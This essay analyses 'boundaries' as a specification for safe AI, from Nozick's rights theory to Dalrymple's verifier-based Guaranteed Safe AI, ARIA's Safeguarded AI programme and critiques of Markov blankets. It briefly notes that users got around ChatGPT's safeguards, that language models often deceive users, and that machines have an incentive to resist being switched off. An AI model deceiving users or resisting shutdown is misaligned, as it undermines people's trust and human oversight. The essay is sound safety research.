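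Nozick argues against letting people cross boundaries freely as long as they pay for the damage. One of his reasons is that full compensation leaves victims no better off than before and gives the whole gain to whoever crossed, much as the liability rule did with Ann's garden. His more original argument is that people would live in fear of being attacked, and those who were never attacked would get no compensation for that fear. Somebody who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might envy the neighbour. But if a stranger said, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," the same person would spend the month afraid. Hardly anyone would be as afraid of losing the use of a car for a while with full compensation.

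Nozick therefore bans crossings that people fear even when they expect payment. This is a good reason not to let an AI injure people whenever it can pay compensation, because they would have to live near a powerful machine that was free to hurt them. He doesn't ban every crossing without prior consent, though, because the victim may be unknown in advance or unable to answer because of a vow of silence. In such cases he would allow some crossings that people don't fear, with compensation afterwards, if the benefits were great enough. He concedes that he has no precise principle for how great they must be.

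The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a "risk pool", in which each may impose normal risks on the others in exchange for accepting theirs. Nozick thought this less fair than paying people for each risk but far more practical. It is most unfair to children who die from these risks before they can benefit from imposing any. The bargain also depends on reciprocity. A driver who endangers pedestrians is usually a pedestrian at other times, but an AI cannot be injured in this way, and its owners may live far from the people it endangers.

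Forbidding a risky activity also burdens the people it is forbidden to. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a driving ban would seriously disadvantage him. Nozick's principle of compensation would require the people made safer by the ban to compensate him, for instance by helping with his taxi fares. If an AI protected people's boundaries by stopping others from doing dangerous things, it would owe something similar to some of the people it stopped.

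### Every trace of smoke

Smoke from a fireplace enters the neighbours' lungs without their consent. Peter Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that natural-rights theories in the tradition of John Locke are too strict about pollution and too lax about risks that never turn into damage. If every unwanted particle violates somebody's rights, the theory restricts much of the freedom it was supposed to protect. If only actual damage counts, people may endanger each other's lives as long as nobody is harmed. Railton thinks the usual repairs raise more problems than they solve and lose much of the theory's original appeal.

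Zwolinski makes the same objection to the economist Murray Rothbard, a leading defender of non-aggression. Rothbard accepted that his principle prohibited industrial pollution, but Zwolinski points out that it would also prohibit driving, smoking and wood fires. In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono raised a similar problem for AI boundaries, asking whether the carbon dioxide in a person's breath is a violation, or a little ethanol, or a lot. He couldn't think of a single convincing rule. Critch's definitions don't provide one either, because smoke that people breathe in doesn't increase infiltration, and nobody decides whether to allow each breath.

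Ignoring effects below some threshold is not enough, because small effects add up. Nozick saw that acts that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. If ten thousand factories each stay just under the limit, the air may still be unfit to breathe, and ten thousand copies of an AI could cause harm in the same way. The limit therefore has to apply to the total, and somebody has to decide which factories may pollute. Nozick doubted that anyone in a world without a state would be entitled to make that decision.

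For pollution, Nozick turns to compensation. He would permit an activity if the people who benefit could pay for the damage and still be better off, so airlines might soundproof the houses near an airport and pay for any remaining loss in their value. Compensation fails when the harm is thinly spread. If a polluter costs every American 20 cents, no individual will sue, though with today's population the total is nearly $70 million. Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on everybody's behalf. He therefore no longer requires prior consent for a large class of boundary crossings, and he relies on courts to estimate what they cost.

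J. C. Lester proposes another libertarian way out in *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression*. He argues that banning smoke also aggresses against people who need fires for warmth and cooking. When every option involves some aggression, he says, the policy must be to minimise it, and one side might pay damages to the other. This is sensible for household fires, but it replaces the constraint with the kind of goal that Nozick rejected. Limiting it to unavoidable clashes would help, but somebody would still have to decide which clashes are unavoidable.

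Aaron Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, keeps an individual right but narrows it to a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally. An AI could apply this only if it knew what counts as reasonable care, which depends on custom and on the value of the activity. Peter Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, distinguishes infringing a right (crossing its boundary without permission) from violating it (doing so without a conclusive justification). On this view, a scratch or a puff of smoke crosses the boundary but may still be permissible, so the theorist has to explain what counts as a conclusive justification. Zwolinski, in *Libertarianism and pollution* (Institute of Economic Affairs), concludes that non-aggression gives good guidance about theft and rape but poor guidance about car exhaust, acid rain and climate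 change, where huge numbers of people each contribute a little.

### How much agreement there is

The case from rights would be especially useful to AI designers if people with very different moralities accepted the same minimum. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks ordinary morality already contains it. In his view, common sense would condemn most government actions if a private person did the same kind of thing (Econlib, 2013). Zwolinski agrees that nearly everybody thinks it wrong to steal, to club an innocent person or to force others to work, but he argues that common sense treats this as a strong presumption, not an absolute ban. Few people would refuse to scratch one finger lightly to save the whole world, an example he takes from David Hume.

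The presumption does have support from several moral traditions. Lockeans and Kantians defend it as a matter of respect, and Mill's followers defend it because it usually makes lives go better. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people must weigh several basic duties case by case, considered the duty not to harm more demanding than the duty to help. In 2001 Nozick divided ethics into layers and said that a society may enforce only the first, the "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights. People who disagree about the higher layers could in principle still accept the first.

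People disagree about whether a moral minimum can consist only of prohibitions. Many utilitarians see no basic moral difference between killing someone and knowingly letting the person die, so they think a rule that never requires help leaves out half of morality. Mill accepted a limited version of this, since his list of enforceable duties includes some duties to help. John Rawls and Nozick both objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, but Rawls concluded in *A Theory of Justice* that a just society may redistribute wealth, while Nozick saw forced redistribution as sacrificing some people to others. Even the apparent consensus on aggression depends on how the word is defined. Zwolinski once wrote that Rawls and Nozick held the same view of aggression, and Lester replied that Rawls's idea of freedom permits much that libertarians would call aggression. Whether an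 AI that never crossed a boundary would be safe enough is a separate question.

Dalrymple chose a broader moral theory than Nozick's. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says that his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He takes this division from Garrett Cullity's *Concern, respect, and cooperation* (2018), which treats the three as independent foundations of morality. People can be affected for better or worse, which calls for concern; they can act for reasons of their own, which calls for respect; and they can do things together, which calls for taking part.

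Boundaries fit respect best, because in Cullity's theory respect for other people's self-expression requires only non-interference. Concern for their welfare, by contrast, calls only for positive responses, such as promoting and protecting it, as Thomas Hurka (2018) explains in a review also titled *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. Hurka objects that we also have a separate, stronger reason not to cause pain. It may be wrong to hurt a baby to spare someone else slightly more pain, and respect for autonomy doesn't explain why, since a baby can't give or refuse consent. He would attach two reasons to each foundation, a weaker one to promote the good and a stronger one not to destroy it. Dalrymple's injunctions keep only the stronger reasons, so he has taken Cullity's headings without the duty to help that Cullity puts under concern.

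Cooperation is the hardest to express as a boundary. When Lakin asked for an example, Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a model of the world, then defining a cooperative game in which each of them is a player. The AI would have to treat them as players even if it could predict them so well that it would otherwise regard them as part of the environment. He added that he hadn't thought much about this.

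Sophie Grace Chappell, in *Cullity, Garrett, Concern, Respect, and Cooperation* (2024), asks why there should be exactly these three foundations, and what Cullity would say about beings we can't cooperate with. She also quotes a principle he attributes to Aristotle, that no usable algorithm for moral judgement removes the need for discernment. Cullity can accept this because he is writing for people, who can use their judgement when concern and respect conflict. Dalrymple wants software to check an AI's plans before anyone carries them out, so he would have to settle such conflicts in advance or leave them to people.

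## The case from engineering: boundaries as a specification for safe AI

Aviation engineers already do a smaller version of what Dalrymple wants. Before anyone flies with a flight controller, they write down what it must never do, in a language that a computer can check, and obtain evidence that it complies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding powerful AI to at least the same standard. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper uses "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach that gives a system a quantitative safety guarantee and doesn't rely on testing alone.

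They object that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also hold only if future conditions resemble the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, unless other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. Theory can make designs safer, as it did for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but after engineers understood the forces better, the rate fell below 0.4% a decade.

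### Three parts and a certificate

A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is software that uses the world model to check a plan or program against the specification and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. Without a certificate, the plan doesn't go ahead. The strongest certificate is a proof that the plan always meets the specification, and a weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation.

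Suppose a hospital's AI plans a movement that takes a robot arm close to a nurse, and the specification allows at most one collision in 100,000 passes. According to the world model, the arm stops unless its camera and its laser sensor both miss the nurse. Each misses her at most once in 1,000 passes, and the failures are independent. The verifier multiplies the two:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

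One in a million is well inside the limit, so the plan passes. But if steam from a steriliser can blind both sensors at once, the true risk may be as high as one in 1,000, a hundred times the limit, even though the arithmetic is correct. Such guarantees hold only if the world model is right, so Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs. In their self-driving example, a backup controller with a smaller set of core rules takes over when an assumption fails.

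The verifier doesn't need to know how the AI arrived at a plan, which makes the method attractive for AI systems that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale for how much a specification covers. At the bottom, people judge the system by intuition or have no specification at all. The middle levels include hand-written rules for limited properties, and logical rules in which a neural network connects words such as "person" to physical things. Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety come near the top. The top level is a specification of everything humans might want in every context, which is the aim of teaching an AI human values. A boundary specification would belong one step below the top, or in the middle if a neural network has to find the people.

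### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's December 2022 design, the Open Agency Architecture, applies this method to AI that may be far more capable than people. Language models would help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model, mostly as prohibitions on violating Markov blankets, with a few positive goals for the task. People would extract from the boxed AI only plans that solve a limited task over a limited period and pass the check. Dalrymple offered this in answer to the worry that superintelligent machines might negotiate with one another over values while humans were too weak to take part. His design doesn't require any machine to care about humans for their own sake.

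The design depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, "deontic" meaning to do with duties and prohibitions. He supposes that there is a set of features, understandable to people, by which one can score any course of events over a limited period, with 0 as the best score. The hypothesis makes two claims about these features:

- If all of them are near 0, humanity very probably survives with its future intact.
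- Technology within reach of present science can very probably bring all of them to 0.

The two claims are in tension. If the list includes a feature that measures smoke entering people's lungs without their agreement, it protects people more, but no plan that involves a fire can score 0. Dropping that feature lets more plans score 0, but the list then no longer covers smoke. Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis with an actual list.

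A plan that violates nobody's boundary has the best possible score, 0 violations, so a system can satisfy this specification completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of safety specifications because the system then gains nothing by optimising further. By contrast, a plan to make people as happy as possible can always be improved, perhaps in ways that nobody would welcome. The list of violations still has to be accurate, because a rough substitute for harm may track real harm well in ordinary life but fail badly once a strong optimiser searches for plans that satisfy it.

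### Why boundaries and not values or obedience

In January 2023, Dalrymple briefly described boundaries as less ambitious than human values and less unnatural than corrigibility, a comparison that can be expanded. Many human values are specific to one species and its cultures, and an AI that learned most of them could still lack an important one. Corrigibility is unnatural because a machine can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, so its makers have to build in a willingness to be switched off that conflicts with the goal. Even perfect corrigibility would leave an AI's safety dependent on the people who correct it.

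He also had a more technical reason, which was that a very capable AI may describe the world in concepts unlike ours and may change them as it learns. In a December 2022 remark quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he hoped that boundaries could provide a safety property that can be checked even "relative to alien and shifting predictive ontologies". For example, an AI's model might have no concept matching our word "person" but still contain a region that the rest of the world influences only through a thin layer.

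In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a 2026 dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple also says he expects many kinds of mind to discover the principle of non-coercion independently and broadly accept it. He is less sure about "one human, one vote", because it is hard in general to say what counts as one individual. The same difficulty affects non-coercion, since an AI that cannot tell where one individual ends and the next begins cannot tell whom it is coercing. Dalrymple calls separate, non-overlapping individuals a useful approximation, and says that all the value lies in the overlap between systems.

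Gabriel Alfour, who favours a long slowdown in AI development, disputed the expected agreement in another 2026 exchange with Dalrymple, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* Dalrymple had cited the rights to life and property as evidence of moral progress. Alfour answered that these rights are far from standard, and that their many qualifiers show how little anyone understands them. Dalrymple's best reply was that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. Similarly, people might agree on clear cases of coercion long before they have an exact concept of it. A verifier needs the exact concept, however, so the reply supports the expected agreement more than it supports the specification.

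Dalrymple's view of human values as a target has also changed. By 2026 he thought language models had learned from human writing a fairly good idea of what it means to be good, and he put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable. Alfour objected that the same models regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agreed that they often deceive users and said he wouldn't trust them in critical systems without formal verification. He therefore still wants the verifier, but he needs boundaries less as a substitute for values than when he proposed them.

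### When an action pierces a boundary

Software can score a boundary feature only if a violation has an exact definition. In January 2024 a reader of the forum post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked what "piercing" a membrane meant and listed awkward cases. Dalrymple replied with a definition that uses three models of the same events.

The first is the most detailed physical model available. The second is a simpler model that treats the person as a bounded agent, with an interior that the environment can affect only through the passive boundary. The third has the same parts as the second but allows influence to cross the boundary anywhere. Both simpler models make errors in predicting what the physical model says will happen, and the difference between their errors is the cost of treating the person as bounded:

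gap = error of the bounded model − error of the best model without the restriction

An action pierces the boundary if it makes this gap larger than it would otherwise have been.

The definition is close to Critch's. The gap at each step equals infiltration plus exfiltration if error means average surprise in bits, each model forecasts the system and its surroundings separately, and both models are refitted to whatever happens. This is because infiltration and exfiltration are the bits a forecaster loses by ignoring direct influence in each direction. If the bounded model is instead fixed in advance, based on how people normally live, the gap also grows when something stops a person from functioning as people normally do. Dalrymple's rulings on the reader's cases make sense only on this second reading.

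The reader first asked whether speech that distracts someone, without any other contact, pierces the boundary. Dalrymple thought it probably doesn't. He sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch, and his test is whether the influence arrives by the usual route through the senses. A good model of a person already allows for people losing their train of thought when somebody talks to them, so the interruption adds nothing to the gap. A blast that ruptures an eardrum does add to it, because the injury isn't a change of mind and the model doesn't account for it. He was much less comfortable with advertising and superhuman persuasion, which he called a weak point of the concept.

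Another case was a house that somebody seals in concrete while the owner is inside. Nothing touches the owner, but Dalrymple thought that this probably does pierce the boundary, since people can normally walk out to the street. Some invented numbers show how the definition gives that result. Suppose the bounded model says that an owner who tries to reach the street succeeds 99% of the time. On ordinary days this is accurate, the unrestricted model does no better, and the gap is zero. Once the concrete has set, every attempt fails. The bounded model gave failure a probability of 1%, so its surprise each time is

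log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

In the unrestricted model, the concrete can affect the owner's movements directly, so the model's surprisal is zero. The gap has grown from 0 to 6.6 bits.

If someone refitted the bounded model after the concrete had set, the concrete would no longer count as a violation. An owner who never gets out is easy to predict, and the walls affect the owner only through sight and touch. So the concrete counts as a violation only because somebody decided in advance what a person can normally do. This definition improves on infiltration, which misses both the concrete and a swallowed poison, but somebody has to choose the standard of normal life it depends on. A gift that gave people abilities far beyond the normal range could also raise the gap.

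Comparing an AI's action with what would otherwise have happened creates another problem. Dalrymple accepted that adding more concrete around somebody who is already effectively imprisoned creates no extra prediction error, so an AI that reinforced a kidnapper's cellar would pass the test. If two machines each poured enough concrete to seal a house at the same moment, neither would count as violating the boundary, because the other would have trapped the owner anyway. A specification would have to count the machines' joint effect, as a pollution limit has to count all the factories.

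One commenter asked how a virus differs from a nutrient, given that the cell lets both in and the theory isn't allowed to mention preferences. Dalrymple's definition suggests that they differ in their effect on the model of the cell, which stays as accurate as before when a nutrient enters but becomes badly wrong when a virus makes the cell produce more viruses. This answer relies on an idea of what cells normally do, though not on the cell's preferences.

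Software could not yet apply the definition to a real person. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple called Critch's single global clock "clearly inadequate" and preferred an ordering in which one event precedes another only if the first could have influenced the second. He also had no formal account of "boundary protocols", which would cover consent to surgery.

### What ARIA has built

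ARIA, the British research agency, gave £59 million to Dalrymple's programme to build a verifier. The programme has run since mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The first plan also had a political purpose. By showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, researchers would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In 2025 ARIA still described the programme's aim as developing the safety standards needed for transformational AI.

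The plan changed because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains why he stopped a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team just before applications closed. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the team was supposed to develop, so it was more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools.

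It later cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page from mid-2026, explains that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can run without it. In spring 2026, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reported that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, and had stayed on as technical adviser.

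In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents write formally verified software. Its teams are designing a common language for world models, specifications and certificates, and an open-source platform for storing and checking them. One early project modelled pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

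By September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the theory projects as closed and others as active, with rolling funding open for cybersecurity. In early December the agency's website still marked the programme as open. One active project develops double categorical systems theory, the mathematics that participants in the Berkeley workshop recommended for boundaries. ARIA funds it as a way to describe systems in general, not as a theory of what an AI may do to people.

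No specification in the revised thesis encodes the boundary of a person. Ammann mentions that a specification might set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Dalrymple's definition of piercing also uses doing nothing as the baseline, but Ammann's example leaves "harmful" undefined.

The nearest thing to a boundary specification is a firewall. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for demonstrating the tools. It would protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once used dedicated wires and now run over the internet. Critch had included an office firewall among his first examples of boundaries, but ARIA doesn't describe the project in terms of boundaries. A firewall's specification covers which traffic may pass between two points, but not how an authorised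 message affects the people who read it.

There is good evidence that engineers can defend this kind of boundary. Formally verified software components from HACMS, a programme of the US defence agency DARPA, withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Roboticists also routinely write collision-avoidance specifications that protect something close to the boundary of the body. In each case the designers knew what they were protecting and could state in advance what must stay out.

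### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The most common objection to guaranteed safety is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must itself have a good model of the world, so such models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

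The first reply is sound but can be expensive. In their own simple example, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a plan that passes verification then stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a step lasts a minute, a week has 10,080 steps. The guarantee for the week is then about 99% if ε is one in a million, but about 0.004%, which is useless, if ε is one in a thousand. This is a good reason for Dalrymple's insistence on limited tasks over limited periods.

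The second reply is weaker than it seems, because a machine needs to predict only one way of hurting people well enough to carry it out, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every relevant effect of the plan. Such models can easily omit something. For example, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips that the proofs didn't describe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building up from simple components that each have their own proof, starting with sensors and memory. That could work for chips, but they concede that in biology even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

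Boundaries might help most with modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Instead, the model could list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier would check that the plan is safe for all of them. This suits a boundary specification, which leaves a person's decisions to that person. But it conflicts with the prediction-error definition if the range is too wide. If the model allows for an owner either reaching the street or staying indoors for a month, trapping the owner inside with concrete would cause no prediction error. The range has to be wide enough to leave people free but narrow enough to exclude imprisonment.

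In 2026 the programme's claims about subjects such as epidemics, the climate and the economy became more modest. Ammann suggests that verification in these areas may have to check whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. An AI that affects how people live would usually be working in areas like these.

### Can anyone afford the proof?

The other main doubt is how much work proofs take. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised work, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly as systems grow. The reply is that AI can do this work without having to be trusted, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker of a few hundred lines can catch the errors of a far more complicated prover. For a neural network that controls a power grid, a second network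 can learn a "certificate", a mathematical function whose existence guarantees that the grid stays stable. Training the certificate may be difficult, but checking it takes much less work.

This reply has become much stronger since 2024, as AI systems have grown far better at writing machine-checked proofs. But easier proofs don't reduce the work of deciding what to prove. Ammann observes that as verification scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine those most carefully. A proof that an AI's plan never pierces anyone's boundary would provide little assurance if it relied on a wrong model of a normal person.

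Dalrymple had hoped that boundaries would make the specification easier by avoiding the question of what people prefer. The programme now funds researchers to study how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks and specifications. An energy grid requires such agreement because somebody has to weigh the price of electricity against the chance of a blackout. Whether people must also negotiate where a person's boundary lies depends on whether its location is a fact that observers can discover.

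## Are boundaries found in the world or drawn by the observer?

Critch favors boundaries over preferences partly because several observers can measure the same boundary. This is an advantage only if the observers would all put the boundary in the same place. Critics reply that Markov blankets reveal boundaries only within a model someone has already built, and that the boundaries would be elsewhere in a different model of the same person.

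### From a model to a membrane

The most detailed version of this objection concerns Friston's theory. *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) compares Pearl's blankets, such as the alarm and earthquake around the burglary, to features of a map, and Friston's to features of the territory. A scientist can use a "Pearl blanket" to shorten a calculation without believing that anything in the world corresponds to it.

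To show how one idea turned into the other, Bruineberg and colleagues examine a simulation of a "primordial soup" that Friston published in 2013. Particles drift in a thick fluid, affect one another only at short range, and settle into a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically and treated the record as a Bayesian network. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the interior, then identified their parents, their children and their children's other parents. In a picture of the blob, the particles he identified this way surround the eight like a cell membrane.

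The ring is less impressive than it looks. Particles in this soup act only on close neighbours, so the ones that directly affect the eight interior particles must lie near them. Friston also left the mechanical forces out of his network without explaining why, and fixed the size of the interior in advance. If he had chosen a different interior, he would have found a different blanket, because the method finds the edge of whatever the observer has chosen as the inside.

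Allen and Friston blur the distinction further in a later paper (2018). They write that an organism's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", and on the next page that a system exists only by conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". In the first passage the blanket is a description of the boundary, while in the second it is the boundary itself, which can rupture and which the system has to conserve.

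A knee reflex shows why the difference matters. When a doctor taps below the patient's kneecap with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire and the leg kicks. The patient's brain can also make those neurons fire. If we take the brain's command as the interior, the firing of the neurons is its child and the hammer blow is that child's other parent, just as the earthquake is the alarm's, so the hammer blow belongs to the patient's Markov blanket. Counting the spinal neurons as interior too doesn't help, because somebody else could kick the leg and would then be in the blanket. Critch avoids the problem by dividing the world into interior, boundary and environment before he measures anything, so he relies on the observer's choice too.

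Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that Friston's followers must choose between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries. The first option is harmless but doesn't show where organisms end. The second requires further premises about the world, and any conclusion about boundaries then depends mostly on those premises. Some writers have wanted both. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2019 paper that says blankets result from a system's own dynamics and later describes "placing" one around *Homo sapiens*.

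One of the 35 commentaries published with the article replied that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to produce a single boundary, and that a theory can need extra assumptions that aren't arbitrary. That seems fair, since a physiologist and a tax lawyer can draw different boundaries around the same person and both be right. Another commentary argued that any agent that chooses its actions has to model itself as separate from what it is learning about. On this view, the observer who draws the boundary is the agent itself. A boundary that people draw around themselves has more moral authority than one drawn by an outsider, but to find it an AI would have to infer people's models of themselves, which is probably no easier than inferring their preferences.

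In a more hostile commentary, *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, Nave (2022) argues that organisms differ from machines because they keep destroying and rebuilding their boundaries. She writes that stable Markov blankets may exist somewhere in nature, but organisms don't have them. Her view fits the biology of autopoiesis better than it fits Friston's account, and it is a reason to doubt any definition that identifies a boundary by its parts. Bruineberg, Dołęga and Dewhurst (2022) answered the commentaries in a single reply, *The Emperor Is Naked*.

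### When influence runs both ways

Friston's claim that anything with a Markov blanket behaves as if it were making inferences about its surroundings also has mathematical problems. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that Friston's papers sometimes define the blanket by requiring that the interior and the environment never act on each other directly, and sometimes by requiring that the two be statistically independent once the state of the boundary is known. They proved that neither condition implies the other.

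Their counterexamples are systems of linear equations, but a coin-toss example shows the same thing. Suppose that the boundary tosses a fair coin every second, and that the interior and the environment each write down the previous result. They never act on each other, so the condition on influence holds. But their notes always match, which means they share one bit of information that the present toss doesn't explain, so the condition on probabilities fails.

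Now suppose the environment tosses a fresh coin every second and the interior copies the result a second later. At any moment the interior holds the old result and the environment the new one, so they are independent. The condition on probabilities holds even though the environment completely controls the interior. Critch's infiltration is correct in both cases, 0 bits in the first and 1 bit in this one, because it compares one moment with the next.

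Friston and his colleagues later added an assumption that removes certain circulating flows between the parts. Biehl and colleagues showed that this assumption, combined with the condition on influence, leaves the four parts in a chain: environment, senses, actions, interior. The interior could then learn about the world only through its own actions, which makes "senses" a doubtful name. Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the original version of the lemma connecting having a blanket with making inferences. They left open whether Friston could repair the argument, and their criticism doesn't affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy.

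Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the required conditions hold in some of the simplest systems that can both sense and act, with linear equations, weak connections and random noise. The conditions held only for a very narrow range of settings, in which sensing and acting were symmetrical in a way that is highly unusual for living things. They usually fail because what an animal does changes what it senses next, and this feedback makes correlations build up over time and spread past the boundary. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, add that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks that have no loops and don't represent time.

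Aguilera and colleagues also object that the principle concerns averages over many histories and may reveal little about what one organism will do. They compare it to saying that a population maximises its number of offspring on average, which doesn't describe how any particular animal behaves. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, reply that the critique misinterprets surprise and free energy, particularly where each reaches its minimum. They also credit the critique with helping to improve the theory.

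Most of this doesn't affect Critch's formulas, because he builds time and feedback into them. But it means his supporters can't cite Friston to show that anything that lasts must have a boundary of the right kind. They have to show separately that each kind of system they want to protect has one.

### A blanket around a grasshopper

Demski accepted the critique of Friston but thought there was a simpler reason Markov blankets couldn't represent the boundaries of agents. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (20 November 2023), he set out an argument by Sam Eisenstat. The argument uses a physical model of the world in which each variable describes a small region of space at one moment. The task is to choose a set of variables that encloses an animal and nothing else. This is easy if the animal stays still or moves along a path that is certain in advance.

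A Markov blanket cannot exactly follow a moving animal if the animal's path depends on what it senses. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on some stimulus. A blanket that covers both possible paths will include some empty air, while a blanket around only the regions that the grasshopper is certain to occupy will miss it after the hop.

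Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help an observer find its boundary. A Markov blanket is a property of a model in which some things are still uncertain. Once the observer knows every value, any set of variables is trivially a blanket, because known facts can't add information about one another. Including a variable for "the grasshopper at noon", wherever it is, requires the modeller to have already picked out the grasshopper, so the blanket isn't needed to find it.

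Wentworth replied that Demski had considered only "structural" blankets, which cut a network at particular nodes. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that, once known, makes the inside independent of the outside. The temperature and light at the grasshopper's surface could be such a variable, and its definition does not change when the grasshopper moves. Another commenter pointed out that Critch's definition already allows this, because he defines the boundary as a function of the state of the whole world.

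Demski marked the post as no longer endorsed and referred readers to Wentworth's comment. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* mentions three other alignment researchers who had disagreed with the objection. But Wentworth conceded that the simplest setup still doesn't specify where the agent is. Demski similarly wrote that one can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Wentworth's comment therefore shows that a moving animal can have a Markov blanket, but doesn't give an AI a way to find it.

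The reply also has a drawback, because a random variable that somebody defines on top of a causal network may have no inputs or outputs. A blanket made of nodes does have them, since arrows enter and leave every set of nodes in the network. Critch needs inputs and outputs to tell perception, where the world affects a person, from action, where the person affects the world. Demski eventually conceded in his title that agent boundaries might be Markov blankets if the blankets are non-causal, and that concession describes the outcome more exactly than "no longer endorsed".

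The wider definition also lets in too much. If the "blanket" is a complete copy of the interior, anyone who knows the copy can learn nothing more about the interior from the environment, so the copy passes the test whatever the interior is. A usable definition would have to require that the blanket be small or lie between the two sides in some causal sense, and either condition brings back part of the problem Wentworth had solved.

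A different reply was that Eisenstat's starting point is wrong, because physicists study objects and treat position as one of an object's properties. On this view, a hop changes the grasshopper's properties but not its boundary. Another reader asked how an AI would identify those properties in the first place.

### Which histories count

Infiltration also depends on φ, the probability distribution over histories that the observer assumes. Dalcy, a LessWrong writer, explored this with gliders in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. If φ contains only histories in which a lone glider crosses an empty world, so little happens that many divisions of the world besides the glider's boundary will also have low infiltration. Dalcy called this accidental boundary-ness. If φ includes bullets and collisions with other patterns, the accidental boundaries fail, while a glider that dodges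 bullets keeps its boundary. But someone still has to decide to include bullets in φ and to exclude histories in which everything decays into noise.

A gas that always seeps through the skin adds nothing to infiltration, and rare events add very little. Suppose a wall has a hole so large that the interior copies whatever the environment does, and a bullet arrives with probability p at each moment. If the passive boundary carries no information about the bullets, infiltration equals the uncertainty about whether one arrives, h(p). This is 1 bit if bullets arrive half the time but only about 0.08 bits if they arrive 1% of the time, although the hole is the same. An engineer who fires a test bullet will find the hole immediately.

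Dalcy also concluded that a definition of boundaries should rest on causal models and on interventions, which change one part of a system to see what happens to the others. The model should describe the world's stable mechanisms, such as guns that fire in random directions and food that is hard to find. These mechanisms would determine which histories are realistic and which interventions are worth trying.

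This is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the choice entirely, because somebody still has to list the mechanisms. A powerful AI is likely to add new ones, so a boundary that holds against every existing mechanism may fail against a persuasion technique or toxin that nobody has invented yet.

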